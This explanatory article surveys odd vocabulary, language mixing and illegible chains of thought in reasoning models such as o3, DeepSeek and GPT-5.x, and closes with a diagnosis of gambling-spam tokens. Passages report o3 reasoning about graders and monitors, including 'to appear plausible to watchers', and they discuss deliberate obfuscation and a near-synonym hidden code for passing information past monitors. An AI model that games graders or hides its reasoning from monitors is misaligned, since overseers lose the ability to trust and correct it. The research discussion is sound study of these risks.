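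OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, used odd words mainly in its reasoning text. It used the real English words "overshadow", "disclaim", "marinade" and "illusions" where they made no obvious sense, sometimes in strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions".

Much of what outsiders know about these words comes from Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In a 2025 paper on training models not to scheme, Schoen and colleagues compared how often words occurred in o3's reasoning and in general web text from 2017. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent in the reasoning.

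A ratio like this needs careful interpretation, because a rare word can easily reach a huge one. If a word occurs once in ten million words on the web, 60,000 times that rate is six in a thousand, which is still far too many for ordinary prose. The odd words were also more common when o3 answered GPQA science questions than in the tests for scheming, so they can't be a product of a few alarming scenarios picked for publication.

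Finding out when such words arise requires *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training. Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya had access to o3's checkpoints and reported their results on OpenAI's alignment research blog in March 2026. They looked at a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to make o3 more capable, before it had any safety training. They studied its reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored, and tracked the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" across five test scenarios.

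Early in this stretch of training, o3 rarely used these words. Later it used them more, and increasingly to refer to a grader or monitor outside the story it had been given. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual reading to spot them, because "scoreboard" looks ordinary until the reader works out what it refers to. "Autop", which o3 used in phrases such as "OpenAI autop grader", is closer to an invented word. Schoen found that its use also rose from almost nothing during this training, and guesses that it comes from AutoPrompt, a 2020 method for generating prompts automatically.

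Some of this increase may have occurred because o3 also reasoned about graders more often. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain that change, since in one scenario reasoning about oversight became steadily more common while the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The shift in what the words referred to is better evidence that o3's use of language had changed.

Schoen originally attributed the repeated strings to the same reinforcement learning, but they turned out to be much less common in the checkpoints from before safety training. The odd words were already there. A sample that Schoen posted in the LessWrong discussion of *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* includes "But overshadow parted illusions", followed by a readable point about ChatGPT. So o3 seems to have acquired much of its odd vocabulary while learning to solve problems, and most of its repetition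 afterwards.

Safety training included supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text. Schoen suspects that this fine-tuning increased the repetition, which made the model's reasoning harder to read, but accepts that the timing alone doesn't prove the connection.

"Marinade" and "illusions" also appear in reasoning excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max published by the evaluation group METR. As with the goblins, the cause could be training on earlier model output. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn guesses that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models partly on o3's reasoning, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. METR also thought GPT-5 sometimes attributed its tests to the wrong organisation, such as the safety research group Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say these may not have been mistakes, because the o3 model they studied seemed to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or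 evaluation.

### DeepSeek's stray 极

A model can also repeatedly insert a single stray character. In August 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.1, and programmers began finding 极 ("extreme") in their code. In *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a thread on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, a user reported that the character often appeared in file paths and broke them. Asking the model to add a few functions to an existing file was enough to trigger the problem.

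DeepSeek released a revised model, V3.1-Terminus, in September. In its notice, DeepSeek said the model reduces mixtures of Chinese and English and "occasional abnormal characters", but did not name 极 or give a cause. The user on the Cursor forum wrote that the new version fixed the problem.

DeepSeek released the fix as a new set of downloadable weights, and the model card describes the structure as unchanged. That suggests a fault in training more than a fault in DeepSeek's servers. But the update also changed much else. The score on one web research test rose from 30.0 to 38.5, while a programming rating fell from 2,091 to 2,046, so the release doesn't show which change removed the character. Because both versions are open, an investigator could give each the same saved code, cut off just before a stray 极, and compare the character's rank among the possible next tokens.

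### Does reasoning text drift by default?

Schoen thinks o3 is typical. If the reward depends only on results, nothing keeps the reasoning in ordinary English, and the model's use of words will gradually shift unless the developer prevents it. Schoen doesn't expect this shift to produce a new language, and compares o3's reasoning before safety training to hasty phone notes that only their owner can read.

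The pseudonymous writers 1a3orn and nostalgebraist disagree. They think legibility depends on how the model is trained, especially on the kind of reasoning it can already write when reinforcement learning begins, and that strange reasoning is often a sign of a problem in the set-up. Whether the odd words help the model is a separate question, since a word can drift into use without helping.

The checkpoints are Schoen's best evidence because they show the change happening within one model. The gibberish from Meta, an unrelated developer, is a second case. A third is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first imitating worked examples. DeepSeek found that the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. It therefore started the next model, R1, on readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language.

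A good reply from the other side is that no other developer's models write like o3. nostalgebraist has read reasoning from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, Kimi and several other model families and finds all of it much closer to ordinary English than o3's. Some of those models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. If drift were the default, at least one other developer that cared little about legibility should have ended up with something similar. 1a3orn adds that the GPT-5 models are not independent cases if they learned from o3.

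1a3orn also looked closely at the reasoning of DeepSeek V3.2, which drops verbs and abbreviates names as it goes on. This shorthand looks much more like an imitation of people's hurried notes than a code invented to save tokens. DeepSeek penalises long reasoning, which could encourage such a code, but the shorthand doesn't save tokens. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and a 92-token passage shrank to 89 when 1a3orn wrote the words out in full.

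One model's reasoning contained the stray Chinese phrase 也不知到, a mistake for 也不知道 ("don't know either"). 到 and 道 are both pronounced *dào*, and people who type Chinese by sound easily pick the wrong one. A language model doesn't use a keyboard, so it presumably learned the error from text that people typed.

Faulty set-ups have misled researchers at least once. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1, R1-Zero and the open model QwQ often mix nonsense phrases and random words into their reasoning. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated the R1 test with the original code but had a different company run the model. R1 made three attempts at each of 100 GPQA questions, without seeing the answer choices, and GPT-4o rated how illegible the reasoning was.

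| Company running R1 | Average illegibility | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (original test) | 4.31 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita (repeat) | 2.28 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

None of the answers in the repeat scored above 5, whereas 29.4% scored above 7 in the original paper. On the questions where Targon's reasoning was worst, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Both companies apparently used 8-bit weights, so quantisation alone doesn't explain the gap. Jozdien, who wrote the original paper, found the repeat "pretty convincing" and agreed that bad set-ups had contaminated the results. Most of R1's apparent gibberish was therefore probably caused by a serving fault and should no longer count as evidence of drift.

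Claude's readable reasoning seemed for a while to favour the sceptics. Anthropic had said that its recent models no longer received rewards based on their reasoning text, although they did learn from the reasoning of earlier models that had. nostalgebraist took this to suggest that a readable starting point was enough to keep reasoning readable. But Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how the scoring had sometimes included the reasoning after all. That could have kept it readable, so Claude is now weak evidence for either side.

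nostalgebraist's sharpest objection is that Schoen's view seems to fit any result. A model with strange reasoning confirms it, and a model with clear reasoning must have had some hidden countermeasure. Schoen makes much the same complaint in return. Blaming a different bug each time explains every case afterwards and predicts none of them, such as the non-Latin fragments that became common in the reasoning of GPT-5.3-Codex. Both complaints are fair, because developers rarely disclose what they did to a model's reasoning text. In the one case where outsiders know a fair amount, o3, training on that text seems to have made it worse, which surprised both of them.

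The evidence shows that reinforcement learning can change a model's vocabulary, as it did in o3, but not that this is the usual outcome. To find out, someone would have to train two versions of an open model, one that already reasons in clear English and one that doesn't, using the same reinforcement learning with no reward for legibility. If odd words multiply in both, Schoen is right that this happens by default. If they multiply only in the second, the starting point matters more.

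## Testing whether odd words carry meaning or do any work

People who call an odd word "meaningful" may be claiming that it fits the sense of the passage, that the model performs worse without it, or that a reader can learn something about the model's state from it. Any one of these can be true without the others, so each needs its own test.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* reports that the open model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote "the ratio of相似 triangles" in the middle of an English sentence. To test whether the Chinese word fits, an investigator can ask one person to translate it without seeing the sentence and another to fill the gap in the sentence without seeing the word. Here both would probably answer "similar". Neither person should see both the word and the sentence, because a reader who does can nearly always find some connection.

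To test whether the Chinese word affects the model's answers, the investigator removes it from the saved reasoning, or replaces it with "similar", and lets the model continue many times. If the share of correct answers stays the same, the Chinese word had no special effect on accuracy. To test whether such words reveal the model's state, the investigator uses them to predict something else that can be measured. For example, if Chinese words appear mostly when the model is about to fail, their number should predict wrong answers to new problems better than the length of the reasoning does.

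### Translating o3's vocabulary

Some of the odd words in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 are easier to replace with ordinary words than others. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes the phrase "to appear plausible to watchers" from o3's reasoning. "Watchers" seems to mean people who might check the model's work, and the sentence still makes sense with "graders" in its place. "Overshadow" can sometimes be read as "override", but elsewhere o3 uses it as a noun with no clear meaning.

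"Marinade" is harder to interpret. In one set of o3's reasoning texts, 100 of the word's 114 occurrences were in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade", which leaves few other contexts from which to work out its meaning. But the repeated phrase doesn't look like random filler either, because filler would vary.

In an informal experiment, a user asked o3 to create a sudoku puzzle and scattered words such as "marinade", "disclaim" and "illusions" through the request. o3 started on the puzzle without commenting on them. When the user inserted "glitch quantum glitch syntax" instead, o3 remarked on the strange words. The user guessed that o3's own odd words are meaningless padding that shifts the model's internal state in some simple direction.

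This is weak evidence because the user posted only one example of each kind and could see only a summary of o3's reasoning, which may have left out a comment on the odd words. "Glitch" is also a more plausible theme for a puzzle than "disclaim". A second user who sent the same "glitch" request found only a passing mention of "a more glitchy feel". That user also tried near-synonyms of o3's words, such as "renounce sauce renounce visions", and o3 briefly mentioned only the renouncing.

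Even if the result were reliable, it would not settle the main question, because a model might ignore a word in a user's message and still use it in its own reasoning, which o3 writes in a separate channel.

### Six explanations and what they predict

1a3orn's typology lists six possible explanations of why reasoning text becomes strange, and several could apply at once. Only the first three directly predict what would happen if the odd words were removed.

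| Explanation | How the odd words arise | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| New better language | They help the model reason more efficiently | Removing them hurts performance a great deal |
| Spandrels | Training rewards them by accident, along with good reasoning nearby | Removing them hurts little or not at all |
| Context refresh | Filler helps the model break out of a repetitive line of thought | Removing them hurts somewhat |
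| Deliberate obfuscation | The model hides its reasoning from people | They are more common when a person is likely to be checking |
| Natural drift | The vocabulary wanders without becoming better or worse | Penalising them in training costs no performance |
| Conflicting shards | Two learned habits interfere with each other | They appear on unusual questions and don't increase greatly during training |

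In evolutionary biology, a "spandrel" is a feature that arises as a by-product of something useful. 1a3orn compares it to an athlete who happens to win in red socks and then wears them to every important game.

The idea of a context refresh comes from a passage in which o3 repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times each, wrote "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and returned to the task. 1a3orn suggests that the repetition could help by putting distance between the model and its failed attempts. If so, such words should come in large blocks, and models that can call tools should need fewer of them, since a tool's output also breaks up the text. Removing the blocks might not lower the average score, but it should lower the share of problems that the model solves at least once in several attempts, because the attempts would become more alike.

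1a3orn doubts that o3's odd words are deliberate obfuscation. "Marinade" appeared 8,344 times as often in o3's reasoning about science questions as in normal human text, but only 6,943 times as often in alignment tests, where the model had more reason to expect checks.

A hidden code could use ordinary words. One commenter on the typology pointed out that a model could choose among eight near-synonyms, such as a "firm", "robust" or "sound" plan, and pass three bits of information to its later reasoning ($\log_2 8 = 3$). 1a3orn replied that these words already differ in meaning, so a model has little reason to build a second code on top of them. One can test for such a code by paraphrasing the reasoning and checking whether performance drops even though the meaning is unchanged.

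Replacing a word can also distinguish between explanations that deleting it can't. Suppose "watchers" is o3's habitual word for graders, as natural drift would suggest. Deleting it would remove part of the sentence's meaning and could hurt the reasoning, but replacing it with "graders" should make no difference. If instead o3 reasons better in its own vocabulary, even a good translation should make its reasoning at least slightly worse.

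Arun Jose, who posts as Jozdien and wrote the paper on illegible reasoning in R1, took a position in between in a comment on the typology. Jose thinks the odd words may help without being part of the reasoning, because each extra token gives the model another round of computation. On this view, removing them would lower performance slightly.

Another commenter noted that the blocks of dots in GPT-5's published reasoning nearly all contained exactly 16 dots. A string that never varies can't store anything about the problem, so if the dots help, it's probably by giving the model extra computation. But extra computation isn't always useful. When researchers trained a base model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, it performed poorly.

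In all these removal tests, a model that normally writes odd words may do worse without them simply because the edited text is unfamiliar, a problem Jose also raises. Deleting ordinary words also lowers performance. In one experiment, dropping 5% of the words in a base model's reasoning lowered its performance slightly, and dropping 20% lowered it much more. An investigator should therefore delete the same number of ordinary words from a second copy of the text and compare the two drops in performance.

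### Cutting off the illegible part

Outsiders can't run these tests on o3 because OpenAI doesn't publish the model's raw reasoning. Schoen and colleagues did not find o3's vocabulary in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* therefore used open models from other developers.

In the discussion *The unintelligibility is ours*, nostalgebraist quotes the average illegibility scores that GPT-4o gave each model's reasoning. R1-Zero scored 4.59, R1 4.30, QwQ 3.78, and smaller models trained on R1's output about 3.3.

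In the removal test, Jose cut off QwQ's reasoning where it started to become illegible, and accuracy fell. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post from 2026, takes this to imply that the illegible part helped QwQ reach correct answers. But the cut also removes any legible steps that came later. To isolate the effect of illegibility, a test would also need to cut off readable reasoning of similar length at a similar point. If accuracy fell just as much, the loss would come from having less reasoning.

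Jose also generated 100 answers to each of 100 questions to see whether answers with more legible reasoning were more often correct. There was very little correlation overall. On many individual questions, accuracy rose or fell with legibility, but these correlations largely cancelled out across questions.

The main objection is that a faulty set-up garbled the output, and nostalgebraist's repeat of the R1 test supports this. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports another attempt with the original code, which again produced no gibberish. The worst-rated text, with a score of 5, was a long, repetitive but readable argument about a chemical synthesis.

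GPT-4o gave consistent scores when it rated the same texts again, so a change in the grader doesn't explain the difference. But other grader models gave different scores when given the same instructions. GPT-4o also gave higher illegibility scores to coherent switches of language and to passages where the model was merely confused. The score therefore covers several kinds of text, only some of which resemble "disclaim disclaim illusions".

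In a reply to *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, Jose conceded that the set-up was faulty and wrote that it would have been better to test each company's version of the model for accuracy first. Jose suspects that the QwQ results depend less on which company ran the model, but is not confident of this. The removal test used QwQ, so its result hasn't been refuted, but nobody has confirmed it on a server known to work properly.

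Jose also pointed out that illegible reasoning can be worse than clear reasoning and still be better than none, and the objection doesn't refute this. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly when it stops before the illegible part, 50% when it continues illegibly, and 60% when it continues in clear English. The illegible text adds ten percentage points, and clear text adds twenty. The repeat of the R1 test compared illegible reasoning only with clear reasoning, so it can't show whether the illegible part was better than stopping. nostalgebraist agreed, and suspects that the illegible part was no better than stopping, but calls this a hunch.

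### Blocking changes of language

The most direct removal tests concern switches between Chinese and English. When QwQ-32B-Preview solved problems from MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), it switched language on 77.4% of those posed in Chinese and 0.6% of those posed in English. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is built on the same base model but has no reinforcement learning on checkable answers, switched on 8.8% of those posed in Chinese.

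Many of the switches fit the text. The model used English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division" and for stock phrases such as "Final Answer". In one Chinese sentence, it used "undefined" for the result of dividing by zero. The researchers point out that the English word is less ambiguous than the Chinese alternatives and takes one token instead of two.

To test whether switching to English helps a model solve Chinese problems, one study blocked all English words but left mathematical notation alone. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems out of 500. A paired test gave a $p$-value of 0.0017, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

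The researchers acknowledge that blocking words can itself do damage, but the same ban improved accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese university entrance examination. They think the model reasons better in Chinese on these questions but switches to English anyway. So the model sometimes switches when switching doesn't help.

The researchers also tested individual language switches by blocking a natural switch at one position, or forcing one where the model was undecided between the languages, and then letting the model finish the answer. They called a switch beneficial if the answer was correct only with it and harmful if the answer was correct only without it. But changing any word can change the rest of a long solution, so some answers would go from wrong to right even if the language made no difference. A fair comparison would also need replacements within the same language.

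Accidental effects of that kind should be hard to predict. The researchers therefore trained a small network to predict from the model's internal state whether a switch would help, and used it to block or force switches on new problems. Across five random splits of the data, accuracy rose by an average of 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on the exam questions.

The MATH500 result is some evidence that useful switches differ from harmful ones in a way the network can detect. On the examination questions, the network scored practically zero at telling them apart, so its predictions don't explain the larger gain there. The paper calls language mixing "a strategic reasoning behavior". A more cautious reading is that the model tends to switch languages, and that this helps on some problems and hurts on others.

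Reinforcement learning could easily produce such a habit. In a small model that the researchers followed, language mixing increased during training, and attempts that mixed languages scored better than other attempts at the same problem. This is the positive $\delta$ described earlier, which can occur even if the mixing didn't cause the success.

### The cost of DeepSeek's language reward

DeepSeek tried to stop language mixing during training instead of blocking it afterwards. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe an extra reward for R1's reasoning text:

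$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

The total reward was the task reward plus a language score, which was the share of the reasoning in the target language. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point. A correct answer with 90% of its reasoning in the target language gets 1.9, and one entirely in that language gets 2. A wrong answer with reasoning entirely in Chinese or English, whichever is the target, gets 1, so being correct still matters much more. But when every attempt at a problem succeeds, the attempts may differ only in their language scores, and training then favours those with the most reasoning in the target language.

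DeepSeek tested how a reward for keeping to one language affects performance by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model's reasoning mixed languages steadily more during training without the reward, but stayed in one language with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and made programming scores slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people find reasoning in one language easier to read.

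This is weak evidence that R1 reasons better when it mixes languages, though other researchers often cite it for that claim. The test used a much smaller model and found a slight loss in only one of two subjects. Any additional goal might also draw training slightly away from correct answers. A good control would be a reward of the same size for something irrelevant, such as sentences of even length.

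The result also bears on whether natural drift alone explains the strange language. 1a3orn argues that if it did, penalising such language would not reduce performance, and takes the reported reduction as a sign that something else is involved. In mathematics, though, DeepSeek's small model performed about as well with the penalty as without it, as drift alone would predict.

### Apt words in failing text

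OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) includes figures from Apollo Research, which tested a nearly finished version of this coding model for deception and sabotage. Tokens in non-Latin scripts made up 0.55% of the model's reasoning, at least 34 times the share for GPT-5 (0.016%) or a version of GPT-5.2 (0.012%).

Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, which suggests that they carry meaning. It also found that they were more common when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, which suggests that they are a symptom of something going wrong. These findings are compatible, because a word can fit the sentence even if the model chose it over the English word because of a fault. A tired bilingual speaker, for example, may use a word from the wrong language that still has the right meaning.

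The two findings may also describe mostly different words. In an invented example, 100,000 tokens of reasoning consist of 95,000 tokens of ordinary text and 5,000 tokens in loops. If the ordinary text contains 285 foreign tokens and the loops contain 265, the overall share is exactly 0.55%, but the rate in the loops is nearly 18 times the rate in the ordinary text. A single foreign word repeated 50 times in a loop would count 50 times. Apt substitutions in ordinary text and junk in loops could therefore both contribute to the same average.

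Apollo could separate the two by counting each repeated phrase once and checking the translations separately for ordinary and looping text. OpenAI doesn't say how many substitutions were appropriate or report a test with the foreign words removed, so we don't know whether they help the model. The figures also come from tests of deception and sabotage, so the rate in everyday programming could differ.

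### Predicting wrong answers

If foreign words are a symptom of trouble, they should help predict mistakes. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, tested this on about 7,000 reasoning texts from 15 models, written in response to questions in 18 languages. They measured, among other things, how often neighbouring words were in different languages:

$$I = \frac{\text{neighbouring pairs that change language}}{\text{all neighbouring pairs}}$$

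The earlier line "Add one spoonful of чай per cup" has six pairs of neighbouring words, two of which change language, so $I$ is 0.33. An open Qwen model also rated whether the switches used words with the right meaning and whether they read naturally. The statistical analysis accounted for differences between models, languages and questions, so a hard question or a weak model could not produce the result by itself.

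In this first set, how often switches occurred was not significantly related to whether answers were correct. Answers were more often correct when the switches had the right meaning, but more often wrong when the switches sounded natural. In answers to Burmese questions, for example, the switches read smoothly but often used the wrong word. The finding about natural-sounding switches needs some caution because the automatic ratings of naturalness agreed only moderately with human ratings on another dataset (correlation 0.45).

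Lin and Jurgens then trained three models in various ways and collected more than 80,000 further texts. In these, dense switching was associated with wrong answers, and accurate switching was again associated with correct ones. Because the link between dense switching and wrong answers appeared only in this larger collection, dense switching is an uncertain warning sign for any single answer.

These correlations also don't show that accurate switches improve reasoning. A model that understands a question in Yoruba is likely both to translate its words correctly and to answer it correctly. Developers can still use the correlations in a monitor that flags doubtful answers, provided they hold for new models and tasks, but before training models to switch more, developers need to know whether switching itself helps.

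A complete switch of language may be another sign that a model is struggling, though it may not help the model recover. When QwQ was stuck, it sometimes changed completely from Chinese to English, with remarks such as "maybe I made a mistake in calculating the cross product". This happened mostly on harder problems, and the model often failed to solve them even after switching.

### Claims about distress

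Some readers go further and take garbled text as a sign of something like an emotional state. In a comment on 1a3orn's typology, Michael Roe reports that the original R1 sometimes seemed to enter a state where it was "really upset" and its reasoning was nonsense. Roe did not see this combination in the later R1-0528, although its reasoning was still sometimes incomprehensible.

The claim is somewhat plausible because a model could have an internal condition that affects both the emotional tone of its text and its ability to write coherently, whether or not it feels anything. Google's Gemma is a partial precedent, since its grammar broke down in its most extreme expressions of frustration.

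But Roe gives no counts, and much of R1's known gibberish came from a faulty set-up. Emotional conversations may also be longer than others, which leaves more room for errors. Anyone who rates distress from a garbled passage may be influenced by the garbling. A fair test would run R1 on a server known to work properly, with upsetting and neutral prompts of equal length. Raters would judge the emotional tone only from text written before the first garbled word. If their ratings predicted which answers later became garbled, that would support Roe's observation.

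With an open model, researchers could then test whether the condition causes the gibberish. They could look for an internal feature that corresponds to distress and strengthen or weaken it, as the Qwen team did with the feature for Chinese. If strengthening it produced more gibberish and strengthening unrelated features did not, distress in this functional sense would be one of the causes, but this would not show that the model suffers.

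o3's "Ok I'm going insane" can look like a direct report of such a state. It is also a likely thing for anyone to write after a page of senseless repetition, because people say it when they are stuck. To find out which explanation is better, a researcher with access to o3's reasoning could give the text before that sentence to several unrelated models and let each continue it many times. If they often wrote something similar, the remark would tell us more about the preceding text than about o3.

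## A full diagnosis: Chinese gambling phrases in Codex and ChatGPT, 2026

In 2026, users of OpenAI's models kept finding phrases advertising Chinese lotteries, casinos and adult websites in answers that had nothing to do with China or gambling. OpenAI has not published a cause. But users have posted raw output from several models, and the company's open model gpt-oss has the same vocabulary, so outsiders can apply most of the tests described so far.

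### The reports, January to October

*Gpt-5.2 is not following the specified response format, and includes weird tokens* reports the earliest dated case, from 23 January. A user ran a telephone service for patients in which GPT-5.2 had to reply with short commands. The model wrote a correct command to store the caller's number, then added 乐盈, roughly "happy gains". The user's list of such endings also includes 开元棋牌 (a gambling brand), the Thai word for "thirty-one", pieces of Armenian and Georgian words, and the programming phrase "declare function". When the user also had GPT-5.2 grade the answers, the model began to describe the fault, then wrote an endless run of vertical tab characters.

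A few days later, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 reported similar phrases in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which had also written them into a file (*Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*). On 20 February, a Japanese-speaking user added a full log from GPT-5.3-Codex to the same thread. In *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, another developer described GPT-5.2-Chat writing lottery slogans instead of calling a tool. The model then repeated the beginning of the call until the developer restarted the server. *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls* describes the same fault in GPT-5.4, which a company was using to update insurance records.

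By April the phrases were a joke among Chinese developers, according to 爱范儿's *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026) ("Why does ChatGPT keep putting porn and gambling ads in its titles?"). When someone on the forum LINUX DO worried that hackers had compromised a reseller of GPT access, others congratulated them, saying the lottery ads proved that the reseller was really supplying GPT.

Codex's scheduled tasks had been adding phrases such as 天天彩票 ("lottery every day") to otherwise normal progress reports. OpenAI's support staff acknowledged the problem in late July and said they expected future model updates to resolve it. The technology site ifanr (爱范儿) dates the acknowledgement to 25 July, while *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT* (Pinheiro, 2026) gives 24 July, perhaps because of the time difference.

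In mid-August the phrases reached ordinary users, in the titles ChatGPT automatically gives conversations. ifanr reports that by October they had almost disappeared from answers and reasoning text and had become rarer in titles. But on 16 October Pinheiro, who had been chatting with ChatGPT in Portuguese, got a phone notification with 彩在线 under the title. The last two characters mean "online", and the first can mean "lottery".

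### The vocabulary contains the slogans

天天中彩票 ("win the lottery every day") is a single entry in o200k, the vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in May 2024. Variants such as 天天中彩票能, which adds "can", are also single entries. A model can therefore produce a whole phrase by choosing one wrong entry.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs’ Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, had six experts label the vocabulary's Chinese tokens of more than two characters. (A different team developed the Language Confusion Gate.) The experts classed 773 as polluted: 459 for gambling, 219 for adult content, 47 for online video, 14 for unofficial games, and 34 as odd phrases such as "leave something for the master". The vocabulary of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had no polluted tokens, DeepSeek's had 17 and Qwen's had 48.

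The paper, which appeared at the EMNLP conference, gives inconsistent figures for the share of long Chinese tokens that concern pornography or gambling. Its abstract says more than 23%, but its table gives 13.2% and 27.7%, which add up to 40.9%. An earlier version by Zhang and colleagues says "more than 40%". The two versions also give different counts of long tokens, one more than 3,500 and the other more than 1,600, and the table's percentages fit the smaller number. These discrepancies don't affect the count of 773 polluted entries.

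Spam gets into a vocabulary easily because byte-pair encoding makes entries out of strings that are often repeated exactly. Zhang and colleagues found a Chinese news page in a public web collection with normal main text but 67 copies of the gambling phrase 大发快三 at the top and bottom. Ordinary long phrases rarely repeat word for word, so most of the long entries are spam.

A token's position in the vocabulary even gives a rough estimate of how common it was. Byte-pair encoding creates frequent tokens first, so a token's number $i$ rises as its frequency $F$ falls. Zhang and colleagues fitted

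$$F(i) = e^{a}\, i^{\,b}$$

to public text collections, with $b$ negative. In a test on another collection, the method put the polluted share of the Chinese text at 3.13%, when the true figure was 2.14%. They then looked at the name of a Japanese adult-film actress, which is token 185,946 in o200k, and estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's training data. When they mixed such pages into a public collection at that rate and built a new tokenizer, her name became token 181,497, very close to the original.

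These estimates are for the text used to train the tokenizer. If OpenAI cleaned its data before training the models, that data may have contained much less of this spam, or none.

### Did the models ever learn these tokens?

Zhang and colleagues asked OpenAI's models to explain and to repeat the polluted tokens and normal Chinese ones. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Explain normal | Explain polluted | Repeat normal | Repeat polluted |
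|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (older vocabulary) | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo splits the same phrases into smaller tokens that it has learned, so the newer models' weakness comes from encoding each phrase as a single token. These single tokens look like the under-trained tokens described earlier. ifanr concludes that the phrases almost never appeared in the models' training data, because OpenAI had removed the spam before training. Zhang and colleagues assume instead that the phrases appeared in the first stage of training but not afterwards.

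The published weights of gpt-oss fit neither account neatly. About 936 entries have input vectors with a length of around 2. They include reserved tokens and bytes that never occur in valid text, so this is probably the typical length for untrained entries in this model. The vectors for the lottery tokens are much longer, at 208 for 彩娱乐彩票 and 207 for 天天好彩票. The longest vector for an English token, " accordingly", has a length of 247. An input vector hardly changes unless its token occurs in the training text, so the lottery tokens' lengths suggest that at least some of the spam was in that text. They don't prove it, because length also depends on how the developers initialised and shrank the vectors.

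A small test from September 2025 supports the same conclusion. Five OpenAI models, three from the GPT-5 family and the two gpt-oss models, each tried four times to translate 49 of the Chinese tokens with the longest vectors. GPT-5 was right all four times for 18 tokens and wrong all four times for 19. A model that receives a phrase as a single token can't read its characters, so a correct translation means the token appeared in its training data. Eleven of the tokens, including 天天中彩票能, were not recognised by any model in any attempt.

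So "never trained" is wrong for many of these tokens, though it may be right for others. Whether a token was trained also doesn't seem to determine whether it appears in faulty output. In one February answer, GPT-5.2-Chat wrote both 平台总代理 ("general agent for the platform"), which GPT-5 had translated correctly every time, and 东臣, which none of the five models had recognised.

A model can also have trouble reading a token without tending to write it. GPT-4.1 has the polluted vocabulary and fails to repeat about half of the polluted tokens, but the user with the telephone service saw the fault only with GPT-5.2, never with GPT-4.1. The vocabulary made the slogans possible from May 2024, but the known reports start 20 months later, so something else must have changed.

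### Sampling and serving

The GPT-5.2 telephone service ran at temperature zero, so an unlucky draw can't explain its stray tokens. The other reports don't give a temperature.

A temporary server fault is also unlikely. ChatGPT's gibberish of 2024 lasted hours and Claude's stray Thai characters lasted days, but the gambling phrases went on for almost nine months. They appeared on OpenAI's European servers, on its faster priority service, in Codex and in chat titles. GPT-5.2-Chat and GPT-5.3-Codex were separate models, and both had the fault. The spread across products is weaker evidence from GPT-5.4 onwards, because Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Romain Huet as saying that Codex and the main model have been a single system since that release.

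The Codex fragment from January is evidence against the possibility that the software looked up the wrong text for correct tokens. A faulty lookup table would turn the same token into the same wrong string every time, but in the fragment nine different foreign phrases appear in the same place before the word "json". The phrases are also well formed, which rules out the broken character encoding that some forum users suspected.

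These checks don't rule out a fault in serving software that OpenAI kept in use for months, such as code that restricts which tokens a model may write during a tool call. The user in *Is ChatGPT hacked?* had set the maximum number of tool calls to zero and switched off parallel calls, and could not reproduce the fault after removing both settings. The user doesn't say how many times they tried, and a few runs without the fault would be weak evidence that the settings caused it.

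### A failed tool call beside the published format

gpt-oss uses a message format called *harmony*, and OpenAI describes its tokenizer as the o200k vocabulary plus control tokens for that format. Before each tool call, the model writes a header. It gives the sender, the tool, the channel ("commentary" for tool calls) and the data format ("json"), with control tokens in between. The order varies. yanrui27, in *The text I generated using this repository is inconsistent*, noticed that OpenAI's guide puts the channel before the tool, while its code library puts the tool first.

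Both orders appear in the failed calls from Codex, with the tool first in the log of 20 February and the channel first in the January fragment. The table lists the parts of a normal header in the code library's order, next to what the two users found.

| Part of a normal header | Log of 20 February | January fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Control tokens that end one message and open the next | +#+#+#+#+#+ | missing |
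| Sender | assistant | missing |
| Tool | exec_command | apply_patch |
| Control token before the channel | missing | missing |
| Channel: "commentary" | մեկնաբանություն | Commentary |
| Control token before the data format | 天天中彩票不能 | 天天中彩票有 |
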